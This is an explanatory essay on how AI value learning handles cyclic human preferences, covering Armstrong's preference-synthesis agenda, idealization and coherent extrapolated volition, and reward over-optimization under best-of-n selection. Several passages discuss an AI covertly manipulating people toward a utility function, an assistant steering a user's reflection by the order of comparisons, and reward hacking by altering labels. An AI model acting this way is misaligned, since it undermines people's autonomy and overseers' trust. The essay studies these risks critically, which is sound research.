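Endorsing the whole cycle doesn't help either. If the person stands by all three comparisons and this adds 1 to each weight, the weights become 5, 3 and 2. Because 3² is less than 5 × 2, the formula again puts C above B. Someone like Fred, Baumann's diner, who has thought about his cycle and wants to keep it, has no way to get the formula to do so.

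*Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates meta-preferences with an imaginary robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and one on the floor to one in the blegg bin. It also directly prefers the rube bin to the blegg bin. The energy formula gives a compromise between the direct preference and the two smaller steps, as it did with the gap of 4/3.

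The robot has two meta-preferences. The first is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This brings their weights closer, but it isn't strong enough to make them equal. The second is that only preferences involving the bins should count. It outweighs each of the robot's preferences about the conveyor belt, and since weights can't fall below zero, those preferences end up with zero weight.

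The robot dislikes seeing a blegg move along the belt, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else. When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of outcomes, Armstrong gives both groups the same average utility. The first positions on the belt then score above average, so the robot gets positive utility from a blegg simply sitting there. Armstrong says common sense would never make these values positive. The robot's second meta-preference removes them, which hides the error, but the error would remain for a person without such a meta-preference.

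### When meta-preferences conflict

The agenda requires an ordering in which each meta-preference refers only to those below it, but people's actual meta-preferences can refer to each other in a circle. Armstrong's earlier proposal handles this by taking a person's values in every possible order. In each order, every value adjusts the weights of the values after it, and the final weights are the averages over all orders.

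Suppose a person has two meta-preferences of weight 1, each of which fully rejects the other. Whichever is applied first keeps its weight and reduces the other to 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a weight of 1/2. This removes path dependence, but the person never said that each should get half its weight.

A commenter suggested applying all the endorsements and rejections at once, then repeating this at higher and higher levels. In this example, both weights would drop from 1 to 0. Neither would then affect the other, so both would return to 1, and the cycle would repeat forever. The commenter recognised that the method might not settle.

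Self-reference can also cause a problem without a second meta-preference. Many people dislike being told what they want, so if an AI announces their true preferences, they may reject the answer whatever it is. Armstrong has no firm solution, but he suggests involving people in building the utility function and perhaps, if it seems safe, having the AI subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. One commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the utility function, and warned that people would lose trust if they discovered the manipulation.

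When a person has preferences about the synthesis process itself, the designer has to choose a weight that the person doesn't supply. The toy robot, for example, could want the process to reduce each weight by its standard deviation, so that preferences it expresses inconsistently count for less. Armstrong then combines the utility function from the standard method with the one from the robot's preferred method. The weight for the robot's method comes from its meta-preference, while the designer sets a default weight for the standard method.

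This default can decide which option wins. In the three-option example, suppose the weight of A over B has a standard deviation of 3 and the other two weights don't vary. The adjusted weights are 1, 2 and 1, which give B a score of 1.2, A a score of 0.6 and C a score of 0. The standard method gives A a score of 3 and the other two 0. When we add the two sets of scores, B overtakes A only if the person's meta-preference has more than five times the default weight.

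### Do these choices matter?

Armstrong admits that many of his choices are arbitrary, but he hopes that any reasonable set of them would avoid disaster. He argues that the synthesis includes all of a person's preferences, including strong ones against disasters. If the AI extended someone's views on pain and autonomy so badly that those views seemed to favour killing everyone, the person's preference against killing everyone would count heavily against that result. He also expects compromise to be fairly easy, since preferences are rarely exact opposites and the future could have vast resources to share between them.

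We can test this by adding a disastrous option, D, to the three-option example. Suppose the person prefers each of A, B and C to D with weight 20. The energy formula then gives these scores:

- A: 20.5
- C: 19.9
- B: 19.6
- D: 0

D is far below the others, as Armstrong predicts, and none of the changes to the cycle described above would bring it close to them. But the preferences against D also affect the order of the acceptable options. They all specify the same gap of 20 between D and the other option, which pushes A, B and C together and cuts A's lead over B from 3 to 0.9. They also break the tie between B and C in favor of C, although the person prefers B.

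Strong preferences can therefore rule out the worst option without settling which is best. In the examples above, A, B or C comes first, depending on the meta-preferences and the default weight.

Even the protection against disasters depends on how the designer normalises preferences, or puts them on a common scale. *Toy model piece #2* compares a preference that singles out one world as best with another that singles out one as worst. It scales each so that the average utility is 0 and the highest is 1. With 100 worlds, the first preference gives its favourite 1 and every other world −1/99. The second gives the worst world −99 and every other world 1. The second preference's range is 99 times as large, so it has far more influence when the AI adds the two.

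Armstrong considers this desirable, because avoiding one world still leaves 99 to choose from. If the designer instead gave both preferences a range of 1, they would have equal influence, and two people-pleasing reasons for choosing a world could outweigh one serious fear about it.

A strong preference against a disaster also helps only if the AI can recognise the disaster. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on the agenda. Dai valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet, but said the problem belonged to an earlier step, where the AI connects a person's concepts to the world. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a shorter version of the agenda from November 2019, also starts with this difficulty,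 arguing that an AI needs a human theory of mind, which people use instinctively but can't easily spell out.

Armstrong considers such gaps harder to handle than contradictions. People may have no preference for the AI to find when they face a situation unlike any they have considered. He therefore recommends avoiding futures so strange that our moral categories stop working.

Dai had also questioned what counts as a disaster, in response to an earlier sketch of the method. If a single moral theory turns out to be true, a compromise that lets it guide only a small fraction of the universe's resources might be terrible, even if it satisfies people's present preferences. Dai added that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he thinks a single true theory is unlikely, and that he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences of people whose meta-preferences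 are terrible. That answers part of the objection, but the designer must then decide whose meta-preferences to trust.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises a more practical worry about meta-preferences: people often recommend principles of reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. It also argues that the agenda relies on too many hand-designed parts, and that large models with plenty of computing power might solve some of these problems better. A learned method would still have to discard at least one comparison in a cycle, though it might be harder to see which.

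### When the weight of a reason depends on the comparison

The agenda separates a person's reasons, gives each a utility function and adds the functions together. This works poorly if a reason matters more in one comparison than in another, as price does when Fred chooses lunch.

Suppose the AI asks only for Fred's overall preferences and uses Baumann's numbers as weights: 0.299 for spaghetti over pizza, 0.299 for saltimbocca over spaghetti, and 0.199 for pizza over saltimbocca. The energy formula ranks saltimbocca first, spaghetti second and pizza last, so it reverses only Fred's preference for pizza over saltimbocca.

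The result changes if the AI follows the agenda and deals with taste and price separately. The taste comparisons are consistent, with a gain of 0.3 at each step. For price, each $2 saving has a weight of 0.001 and the $4 saving has a weight of 0.799. Because the $4 comparison has nearly all the weight, the formula fits it almost exactly by valuing each $2 saving at about 0.4 for Fred.

| Lunch | Taste | Price | Total |
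|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Saltimbocca | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Pizza now comes first and saltimbocca last, the reverse of the first ranking. This ranking contradicts two of Fred's three preferences instead of one. Fred hasn't changed his mind, and the AI has used the same formula and numbers. The ranking changed only because the AI divided his reasons differently before adding them.

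For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests replacing addition with a smooth minimum, which keeps the total low if any one of them is badly unsatisfied. In the toy model, a robot working alongside another wants to contribute at least as much as its partner. Until it does, its own contribution matters much more to it. A smooth minimum can represent this, but it still gives each outcome one number, so it can't represent Fred's cycle.

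One commenter on the agenda agreed that AI needs some formal way to synthesise preferences but doubted that the result should be a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Armstrong's rule for unconnected groups of outcomes has this fault, because it gives the groups equal averages and so ranks outcomes that the person never compared.

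### From synthesis to extrapolation

By 2022 Armstrong had moved to the company Aligned AI and was working on how to extend people's values to unfamiliar situations. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, gives an example. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always match in these pictures, so a reward based on either gives the same result. If the AI learns to change the words, it could earn a reward for writing "happy" on a picture of someone sad. Aligned AI published a benchmark that tests whether a system can detect that the two features no longer match and produce several candidates for what the reward was meant to track.

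A developer could also keep several candidate orders for a cycle, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and ask the person before acting on any of them. But no order fits all three of the original preferences, and asking again may only confirm that the person holds all three. This differs from the picture example, where both candidates fit all the original labels and one new picture can show which is right.

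Armstrong also left open how extrapolation and synthesis should be combined. An AI could extend ordinary preferences first and then adjust them to meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences. He told AXRP that nobody knew which approach would be better, and that some might fail immediately. Because he thinks there is no true essence of human value to discover, he sees no theoretical guarantee that extrapolation will succeed or fail. He expects experiments to settle more of this than theory.

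## Leaving the cycle to an idealized version of the person

Armstrong's formula combines the preferences a person has now. Another proposal, which philosophers call idealization, is to ask what the person would prefer after learning more and thinking longer. If it works, the designer doesn't have to choose which comparison to drop, because the person's own better-informed judgment settles it.

### Versions of the proposal

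Reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, is a state in which a person's judgments about particular cases fit their general principles. People reach it by going back and forth between the two, revising whichever seems less secure, until nothing conflicts. Someone with a preference cycle has three judgments and perhaps also a belief in transitivity. They could reach equilibrium by giving up any one of the three judgments or by giving up transitivity, so there are at least four possible equilibria.

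The simplest ideal-adviser theory says that what is good for someone is whatever they would want if they knew all the facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote, explains why this fails. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. In a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy* (2007), the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem. He imagines a version of the person with complete knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and no faults of reasoning, and asks what this adviser would want the actual person to want in the actual person's position.

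The best-known proposal to give this task to an AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his basic example, someone asks for one of two boxes because they think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in the other. Giving them the box they asked for would not really help them.

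Yudkowsky describes the quality of an extrapolation with three rough measures:

- Spread is how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wishes are.
- Muddle is how far those wishes contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

A preference cycle is a clear case of muddle, and Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to remove muddle by force. Where the AI can't predict which way humanity will go, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle are too great, an AI at an early stage should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few plausible definitions of "want", for example by extrapolating further or by evaluating things in a second order. If none of these produces a coherent answer, he wants the procedure to fail, since humanity may not want anything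 coherent.

Yudkowsky wrote about CEV for humanity as a whole, but crazy88 and a co-author apply it to one person. They point out that philosophers use ideal advisers to define what is good for someone, while CEV is only a way for an AI to find out. CEV can therefore still work despite some mistakes that would make a definition wrong.

### The case for asking the person

Many cycles seem suited to this approach. Tversky's students overlooked small differences in the chance of winning, and annotators who see two responses at a time may never have considered all three together. Suppose the person in the three-option example prefers C to A only because they wrongly think C is cheaper. When they learn the real price, they drop that comparison and are left with the order A, B, C, without giving up anything they cared about.

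Reflection might also lead the person to withdraw their strongest preference, for instance if they realise that they choose A over B only out of habit. Or they might discover, like Broome's reluctant mountaineer Maurice, that one of the options means something different in different comparisons, in which case they could keep all their preferences.

The person's own revision also has an authority that an algorithm's tie-break lacks. If a program drops the preference for C over A because it is the weakest, or because it came last in the file, the person can reasonably complain that they still prefer C. Someone who has thought about all three comparisons and withdrawn one has no such complaint. They can also explain why they withdrew it, which may help the designer predict their preferences about new options. People did make this kind of revision in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

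The argument is weaker if the same person could just as easily have reached a different ranking. In that case, the ranking is still a judgment they came to hold, but the designer can't say it is what they wanted all along.

### Three orders of reflection, three rankings

Suppose the person reviews the three comparisons one at a time. They go over the reasons for the first two and endorse both. They then see that the third contradicts the first two, so they withdraw it.

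| Endorsed first | Examined last and withdrawn | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | C over A | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | A over B | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | B over C | C, A, B |

The starting preferences and the information are the same in every row. Each final ranking is consistent, and the person can give reasons for it. The ranking is still path-dependent, as it is when a developer deletes whichever comparison arrives last, but this is harder to notice because the person sincerely endorses the result.

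People don't always revise the last comparison they consider, and a strong preference should be harder to give up. We can model this by assuming that examining a comparison last lowers its strength by an amount k, and that the person then withdraws the weakest of the three comparisons.

- If k is below 1, the person always withdraws C over A, so the order makes no difference.
- If k is between 1 and 3, the person withdraws B over C when it comes last and C over A otherwise. Four of the six orders then give A, B, C, and two give C, A, B.
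- If k is above 3, the person always withdraws the last comparison, as in the table.

A drop of 1 would lower the probability of choosing B over C from 88% to 73%, and a drop of 3 would lower the probability of choosing A over B from 98% to 73%. In this model, reflection is reliable when one preference is much weaker than the others and the order has only a modest influence. If all three preferences are equally strong, even the smallest order effect decides the ranking.

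The size of k for real people is an empirical question, and it probably varies with the subject. For example, the verdict of Tversky's student changed with the course of the conversation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem for reflection in general in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). A person's final values may depend on whether they read a certain book before or after having a certain experience, even if they eventually read and experience everything. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but afterward would think it had shown them a better way to live. Carlsmith asks whether the altruist's idealized self should have read it, and finds no obvious answer.

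A designer can't do much to keep reflection on course by asking the person to approve each step before taking the next, because every step in the table is small and the person approves all of them. Asking afterwards whether the process went well doesn't help much either. As Carlsmith points out, people who have acquired certain values will easily approve of the process that gave them those values.

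An AI that helps someone reflect has to bring up the comparisons in some order, so it could decide the outcome without saying anything false. A company that wanted the person to choose A could have its assistant leave C over A until last. Showing all three comparisons together would be fairer, but the person still has to think about one of them first. A designer also can't just repeat the process in another order, because a real person will remember the first attempt and only a simulated one could start again from the same state.

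### Can one adviser judge every option?

Ideal-adviser theories may not avoid the problem. The adviser is supposed to have all the information, but when the options are whole ways of life, it isn't clear that anyone could take it all in and still judge fairly. Sobel calls the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

Sobel's argument starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can change how a person experiences another. In *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer gwern describes the two kinds of adviser that Sobel considers. One lives the lives in sequence and remembers them all, so the memory of earlier lives affects how the adviser experiences later ones. This adviser has the same problem as the person reviewing the cycle, since the verdict may depend on what came first. The other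 forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life, from a very different point of view, may be quite unlike living it. The process might even drive the adviser insane.

Sobel also doubts that there would be only one adviser. People's outlooks change over time, so the idealized version of someone at 20 may disagree with the idealized version at 60. And an adviser who has got used to perfection might think the ordinary person would be better off dead, as someone might think they would be better off dead if they had a severe brain injury.

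The philosopher Connie Rosati raises a related doubt, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Choosing between two ice creams doesn't change who you are, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness does. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain kind of person, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that a person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

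Rosati's point matters for cycles in which the important considerations change from pair to pair. An adviser who changes outlook to suit each comparison would probably repeat the cycle. Giving the adviser one fixed outlook could break it, but someone has to choose that outlook, and the choice may determine which comparison is lost.

Neither argument shows that idealization is hopeless. Norlin replies that Rosati finds puzzles in the idea of an ideal adviser but doesn't prove it impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only to advisers who know everything, so a theory that requires only the information a person can take in might avoid them. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern rejects the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. The objections are also much less serious for everyday choices, because a person can compare two lunches or two chatbot answers without living another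 life.

Even an adviser who understands every option may have cyclic preferences. *Against utilitarianism* describes a 2006 master's thesis by Stephen Campbell in which the adviser compares lives in pairs and uses a points system to deal with ties and intransitivity. If each win earned one point, A, B and C would tie with one point each. The designer would then need another tie-break, which asking an adviser was supposed to avoid.

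### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions the whole approach. His target is subjectivism, the view that things are good for people because people want them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) explains Enoch's main analogy. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, any reading would be correct, so there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch argues that, similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, there is no reason to replace their actual desires with better-informed ones.

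Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. Actual desires give implausible results, as when a woman desperately wants to marry someone who will make her miserable. Idealized desires give better results, but he thinks the only good reasons for using them assume that some things are good whatever people want. He makes an exception for subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

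Sobel answers that idealization helps people understand what an option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, testers might have them cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The testers can do this without any opinion about which flavour should win. Enoch defended his objection in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

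Sobel's answer justifies correcting a false belief about C's price, but it doesn't settle which order of reflection to trust. Varying the order of tasting works because the person has a response to the flavour that the toothpaste was masking. But when the person understands all three options perfectly and the ranking still depends on the order of reflection, varying the order only reveals that dependence, and there may be no hidden ranking to uncover. If a person's considered preferences determine what is good for them, and reflection can lead to three different sets of preferences, no further fact makes one set correct.

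The designer could try to solve this by choosing the best procedure for reflection, but Carlsmith finds problems with every way of choosing one. Giving the person full information seems the most neutral procedure, but facts alone don't tell people how to resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. The designer could use whatever procedure the person currently favours, but people can be as conflicted about procedures as about anything else, and some favour procedures that would lock in their errors. Using the procedure the person would favour after idealization is circular, since the designer first has to decide how to idealize them.

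More checking doesn't clearly help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He still asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another layer of checks. Reflection has to stop somewhere, and in the three-option example the stopping point could determine which comparison the person has most recently given up.

### When the cycle survives reflection

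The cycle may also remain after reflection. Defenders of essentially comparative value expect this sometimes, because some cycles don't depend on ignorance or confusion. Baumann's diner, Fred, could know every price and the exact taste of every dish and still have cyclic preferences about lunch. For each of the three pairs, his adviser might recommend the option Fred already prefers.

It isn't clear that a preference can be irrational if it rests on no false belief. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) takes up this question for intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. He argues that his earlier answer, in *The Moral Problem*, was wrong, and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. If being an agent requires transitive preferences, Fred's adviser could criticise the cycle. But Fred chooses lunch despite the cycle, so that requirement would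 need an argument.

Some theorists define the ideal self as consistent, so anyone who still has a cycle counts as not having finished reflecting. A designer can do the same by continuing the reflection process until it produces a ranking. The result will then be transitive because the procedure requires it, whatever the person's values are like. It is therefore no evidence that their values were transitive all along.

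Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate other values instead of counting as one value among many. He thinks more can be said for it. One answer is that many people want to be consistent, as most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did. But those subjects endorsed transitivity before they knew which of their preferences it would override. Armstrong's worry about idealized reflection also applies, since a person could become perfectly consistent by caring about nothing.

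A designer could check how much the requirement matters by letting some people keep their cycles and requiring others to give a ranking. If people in both groups mostly settle on the same ranking, the requirement has changed little. If those allowed to keep their cycles do so, and the others split among the three rankings, the consistency comes from the requirement.

Yudkowsky's version of CEV allows the cycle to remain. He would let an AI look for a definition of "want" that gives a coherent answer, but only among a few definitions, and the procedure must not create coherence where there is none. The three-option example shows how an AI could break this rule by accident. If it simulated only one order of reflection, it would find a coherent ranking. It would discover the spread only by simulating other orders as well.

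### Averaging, agreement and choice

One reply to path dependence is to average over many reflections. crazy88 and their co-author suggest a parliament, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of the person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths. These versions would vote and trade with one another. No single version has to live every life, so the parliament avoids Sobel's worries about amnesia. The designer still has to choose the parliament's members carefully, since many possible lives might drive a person mad.

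For the strongest order effects, voting brings back the original cycle. If each of the three rankings in the table has one seat, the members vote like the three annotators in Condorcet's example. The parliament also loses the differences in strength between the person's original preferences, because its three majorities are equally strong. Trading might break the cycle if the members care more about some comparisons than others, but the result would depend on the rules for trading.

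Averaging works better when the order of reflection matters less. If k is between 1 and 3 and all six orders have a seat, every member prefers A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. The parliament then has a clear majority ranking of A, B, C.

A more cautious designer could have the AI act only where the reflections agree. When k is between 1 and 3, they all rank A over B, so the AI would never choose B if A were available, but it would have no instruction about C. When k is above 3, they don't agree on how to rank any two of A, B and C, but they could still agree that a disastrous fourth option is worse than all three. Carlsmith likewise expects most of a person's possible idealized selves to reject a life devoted to eating bricks, however much they disagree about other things.

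Yudkowsky also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. But in an update to the essay, he worries that such rules could make a flawed first design too hard to replace, and he no longer treats them as a fixed part of the design.

Waiting for agreement can mean losing all the options when they are available only for a limited time. Fred has to eat something, and going without lunch is probably worse for him than any of the three dishes. An AI in this position could choose a dish at random, which at least avoids pretending that reflection has shown which one is best.

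In reply, Carlsmith accepts that some of this is up to the person. He treats idealized selves as advisers with no final authority. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject it. On this view, a person who gives up their preference for C over A is deciding what kind of person to be, and doesn't have to believe they never really had that preference. Carlsmith admits he can't fully explain how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, but notes that people aren't indifferent about it the way they are when picking between two identical things.

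If he is right, an AI can't make the choice for someone by predicting it. Before the person decides, there may be no single decision to predict, only several they could make, depending partly on how the AI raises the subject. The AI could show them the cycle and the rankings that different lines of thought lead to, then let them choose a ranking or keep all three preferences. Keeping all three is also an answer, but a single score can't represent it.

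## What strong optimization does to the discarded comparisons

Once a developer has settled on a single score, how much the discarded comparisons matter depends on how hard the AI system searches for high-scoring options. If the system picks almost at random, a mistake in the ranking rarely changes what it picks. If it searches thousands of options, it will nearly always pick the highest-scoring one, so a mistake about the top option decides the outcome even when the rest of the ranking is right.

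People who worry about this may have any of three claims in mind.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The system picks an option that lost a sacrificed comparison | The score puts that option first, and the system can find it |
| The loss grows as the system searches harder | A measure of loss that rises with the amount of search |
| The loss has no limit | Options that keep getting worse while their scores keep rising |

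Every option in a cycle loses to another, so the score reverses a comparison whichever option it puts first. The strength of the reversed comparison matters more than the reversal itself, as does whether another objective could have reversed only weaker ones.

### A spectrum of ten options

Suppose a person compares ten options, A0 through A9, in ten pairs. They prefer each option over the one before it with strength 1 (about 73% of the time), but they prefer A0 over A9 with strength 3 (about 95%). Temkin's spectrum argument has this structure, with mosquito bites at A0 and torture at A9. The cycle sum is 9 + 3 = 12.

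Kemeny's rule breaks the cycle by dropping one of the nine steps. They are equally weak, so nine rankings tie. Dropping "A4 over A3" gives

A3, A2, A1, A0, A9, A8, A7, A6, A5, A4

and dropping "A5 over A4" gives

A4, A3, A2, A1, A0, A9, A8, A7, A6, A5.

These two rankings differ only in the position of A4, which is last in one and first in the other. The tie-break can put any option from A0 to A8 at the top. It therefore determines what a system that always finds the top option will do, but it doesn't affect a system that picks at random.

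Least squares needs no tie-break, but its result depends on how often the developer asks about each pair. If all ten pairs appear equally often, each comparison absorbs 1.2 of the cycle sum. That is more than the strength of a step, so the fit reverses all nine steps and keeps only the long comparison. It ranks A0 first and A9 last, with a gap of 1.8 between them.

Now suppose the long comparison appears w times as often as each step. By the sampling rule for a loop, the fitted difference for each step is

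1 − 12/(9 + 1/w)

When w is below 1/3, this is positive and A9 comes first. At w = 1/10, each step has a fitted difference of about 0.37, so A9 leads A0 by about 3.3.

Bradley–Terry fitting switches to A9 sooner, when w falls below about 0.51, and at w = 1/10 it gives A9 a lead of about 5.0. It also limits how much a strong objection can count, because it compares probabilities. Each step is 23 percentage points above an even split, and an objection to A9 can be at most 50 points above. Bradley–Terry therefore puts A9 first, no matter how strong the objection is, if the long comparison appears less than 46% (23/50) as often as each step. Adding steps to the spectrum doesn't change this threshold.

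An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem. At w = 1/10, the long comparison makes up only 1.1% of the data. A score that puts A9 first predicts 72.4% of the person's individual choices, and the best possible predictor, which could represent the cycle, predicts 73.3%.

### Choosing the best of n

A simple way to optimize a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the system uses the score that puts A9 first and each draw is equally likely to be any of the ten options. The system picks A9 whenever it draws A9 at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

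| Number of draws | System picks A9 | System picks A9 after also drawing A0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% |
| 16 | 81% | 66% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last column shows how often the system had the person's preferred option available and rejected it. This happens one time in ten with four draws and almost every time with 64.

The score is the same in every row. If the developer had sampled the pairs equally, the system would end up with A0 at the same rates, overriding the preference for A1 over A0, which has strength 1 rather than 3. More search makes the system follow the compiled objective more closely, whichever comparisons that objective discards.

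Light testing can miss the problem if the top option is rare. If A9 makes up one in a thousand draws, best-of-64 picks it only 6% of the time, but best-of-8,192 picks it 99.97% of the time.

### Do real data leave out distant pairs?

The spectrum leads to A9 only if the developer rarely asks for a direct comparison of the two ends. The available evidence shows that many pairs are missing from real data, but it doesn't directly show that these are the distant ones.

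Xing analysed Chatbot Arena data that began with 57,477 votes on 64 language models. Only 74 pairs, covering 32 models, had enough votes to keep. Those 32 models could form 496 pairs, so about 85% of them had too few votes or none. Xing doesn't break the pairs down by how far apart the models are, and notes that the analysis depends on which pairs the platform showed.

Comparisons of individual responses are even sparser. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), each training prompt has 600 responses from one language model, paired at random. Random pairing doesn't favour similar responses, but it covers only 300 of the 179,700 possible pairs.

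Drawing both responses from the same model also makes pairs of unusual responses very rare. Two responses that each appear 10% of the time make up one pair in 50, while two that each appear 1% of the time make up one in 5,000. If the ends of a spectrum are unusual responses, the data will contain far fewer comparisons between them than between common responses in the middle.

To check for this, a developer could group pairs by how much the responses differ, for example in length or content, and count the comparisons in each group. The fitted scores would be a poor measure of difference because they may already be wrong about the distant pairs. If the developer never asks for a comparison of A0 and A9, the remaining nine comparisons contain no cycle, and the scores fit them perfectly and rank A9 highest.

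### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

Most research on strong optimization concerns a different problem, in which a true reward exists and the system optimizes an imperfect proxy for it. Goodhart's law is the usual summary: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible outputs for a prompt.

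| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks useful in ordinary samples. But it ranks the rare third output first because of a feature unrelated to quality. If we apply best-of-n to these figures, average true acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.76 with 16 and 0.54 with 64, which is worse than a single draw. It falls because larger samples are more likely to include the third output.

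Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this rise and fall in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy models on its judgments. As they optimized the proxies more strongly, the gold score rose and then fell. They measured optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the system's choices have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, this is usually taken to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for 64 draws and 8.0 for 8,192.

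Aouad and colleagues extend this work by varying the amount of training data. They trained three sizes of proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. For their smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly.

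They also recommend letting the system diverge further from the original model as the data grow, up to a limit roughly proportional to log M. This advice makes sense when more comparisons bring the proxy closer to a true reward, but more answers about the same cycle only measure the cycle more precisely.

Neither experiment tests what happens to a real cycle. A gold model gives every response one number, so without added noise its comparisons can't form a cycle. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, but the underlying gold scores still gave a consistent ranking.

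A small error doesn't always become a large loss, even when a true reward exists. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers proxies equal to the true value plus an error. If the error has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, extreme errors are so rare that the highest-scoring options tend to combine a moderately large error with moderately high value. Strong selection then still finds some real value.

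On the other hand, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error in the proxy ruins the outcome. A system can earn a large reward M by reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage that is useful only for reaching the goal. Staying at that stage earns more per step than the average from pursuing the goal, so a system that fully optimizes the proxy never reaches the goal.

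### Can the loss grow without limit?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the best-known result about unlimited loss. It describes the world by several attributes a person cares about and gives an AI system a proxy that omits at least one of them. In the paper's example, a content recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being.

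Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The person has a true utility function that rises continuously with every attribute.
- The proxy rises continuously with each attribute it includes.
- Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means reducing another.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes the result either impossible or bad.
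- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, fully optimizing the proxy drives true utility arbitrarily low if the omitted attribute can fall low enough. Without the compactness condition, at least one proxy can be optimized in a way that avoids this result.

In a simple example that meets the conditions, there are two attributes, a and b, whose total can't exceed 4. The person's utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), so each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before. The system maximizes a alone.

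| a | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 6 | −2 | −7.39 |
| 10 | −6 | −403 |

The person gains at first, because a was too low. After that, each increase in a helps them less and each decrease in b hurts them more. If b can't fall below 0, the system stops at −1.02 and the loss is limited. The theorem therefore requires the low floor as well as the missing attribute.

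This result is about omitted attributes, and it doesn't carry over directly to omitted comparisons, because the theorem requires a true utility function and a person with a real cycle has none. Still, a similar problem could arise if one discarded comparison was the only one in which some consideration mattered. In the mosquito-bite spectrum, for example, a developer who drops the long comparison removes from the data the fact that torture wrecks part of a life.

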